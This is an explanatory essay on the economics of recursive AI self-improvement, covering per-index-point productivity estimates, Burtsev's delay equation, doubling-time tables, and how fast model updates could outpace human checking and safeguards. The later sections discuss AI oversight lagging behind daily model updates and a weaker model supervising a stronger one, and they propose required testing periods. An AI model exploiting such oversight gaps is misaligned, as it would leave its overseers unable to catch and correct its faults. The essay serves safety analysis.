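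Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per index point. When Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. Claude's index score rose by 16 points over roughly the same period, which works out to about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the true gain smaller still, but they also think the gain per point is rising. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

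Retraining time plays no part in this calculation, because a better algorithm raises capability at once in their equations. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes it as part of a delay, τ, between an improvement in AI and its effect on later research. A small extra gain in capability grows at a rate λ that satisfies

λ + vσ = vσR × e^(−λτ)

Here v is the pace of progress, and σ measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. R compares the extra research productivity that a gain brings with the added difficulty of going further. If R is above 1, the gain grows from one cycle to the next. R doesn't depend on the delay, so a long training run slows this growth but can't stop it, as in Forethought's theory. Both results follow from similar simplified assumptions about research, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

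The table shows how long a small gain takes to double. The times come from solving Burtsev's equation for R = 2, with v and σ taken from the start of his reference scenario.

| Pace of progress | No delay | Half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reference scenario | 8.3 years | 9.0 years |
| 10 times faster | 10 months | 17 months |
| 100 times faster | 1 month | 7 months |

A ten-hour delay gives almost the same results as no delay. Shortening a half-year cycle to ten hours would therefore make little difference at the slow pace, but at the fastest pace it would make gains grow about seven times as quickly. Burtsev assumes the half-year figure, which covers everything between an improvement and its effect on research, including testing. He also has no direct measurements for several of his other quantities.

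These claims about the pace of progress rest on very different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Training time to GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold | Measurement |
| AI made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive | Self-reports |
| Research productivity rises 9 percent per index point | Rough estimate based on those self-reports |
| Self-sustaining acceleration needs 15 percent per point | Model output |
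| The pace doubles after six software doublings instead of five | Model output |
| Retraining extends the process from 5 months to 16 | Model output |
| OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day | Scenario |

### Less time between generations

A long training run gives people time to study the current system before the next one arrives. Suppose a team needs 30 days to find a fault and another 30 to develop a fix. If each training run takes 100 days, the team can have the fix ready before the next generation is finished, but if the model is updated daily, 60 more versions will have appeared by then. If these systems also do AI research, each may have written code or training data for the next, so the team has to check that work as well as the weights.

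People could fall behind in checking AI models' work. In AI 2027, they need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. If they need three days, they don't find a mistake from day 10 until day 30, after 20 more daily updates, or a mistake from day 30 until day 90, after 60 more. OpenBrain uses the older Agent-2 to help with supervision, which reduces the work for people but leaves a weaker system supervising a stronger one. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that sudden increases in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

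Retraining time is an unreliable safeguard, because developers don't have to use it for testing and can avoid it with incremental updates. A required testing period could slow the feedback just as retraining time does. In Burtsev's equation with R = 2, if each new system had to be tested for three weeks before it could do research, a gain would take at least three weeks to double, however short the training run. The tests would have to come before the developer's own researchers used the system. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses Agent-2 for research without releasing it to the public, so a test required only before public release would not have slowed the company down.
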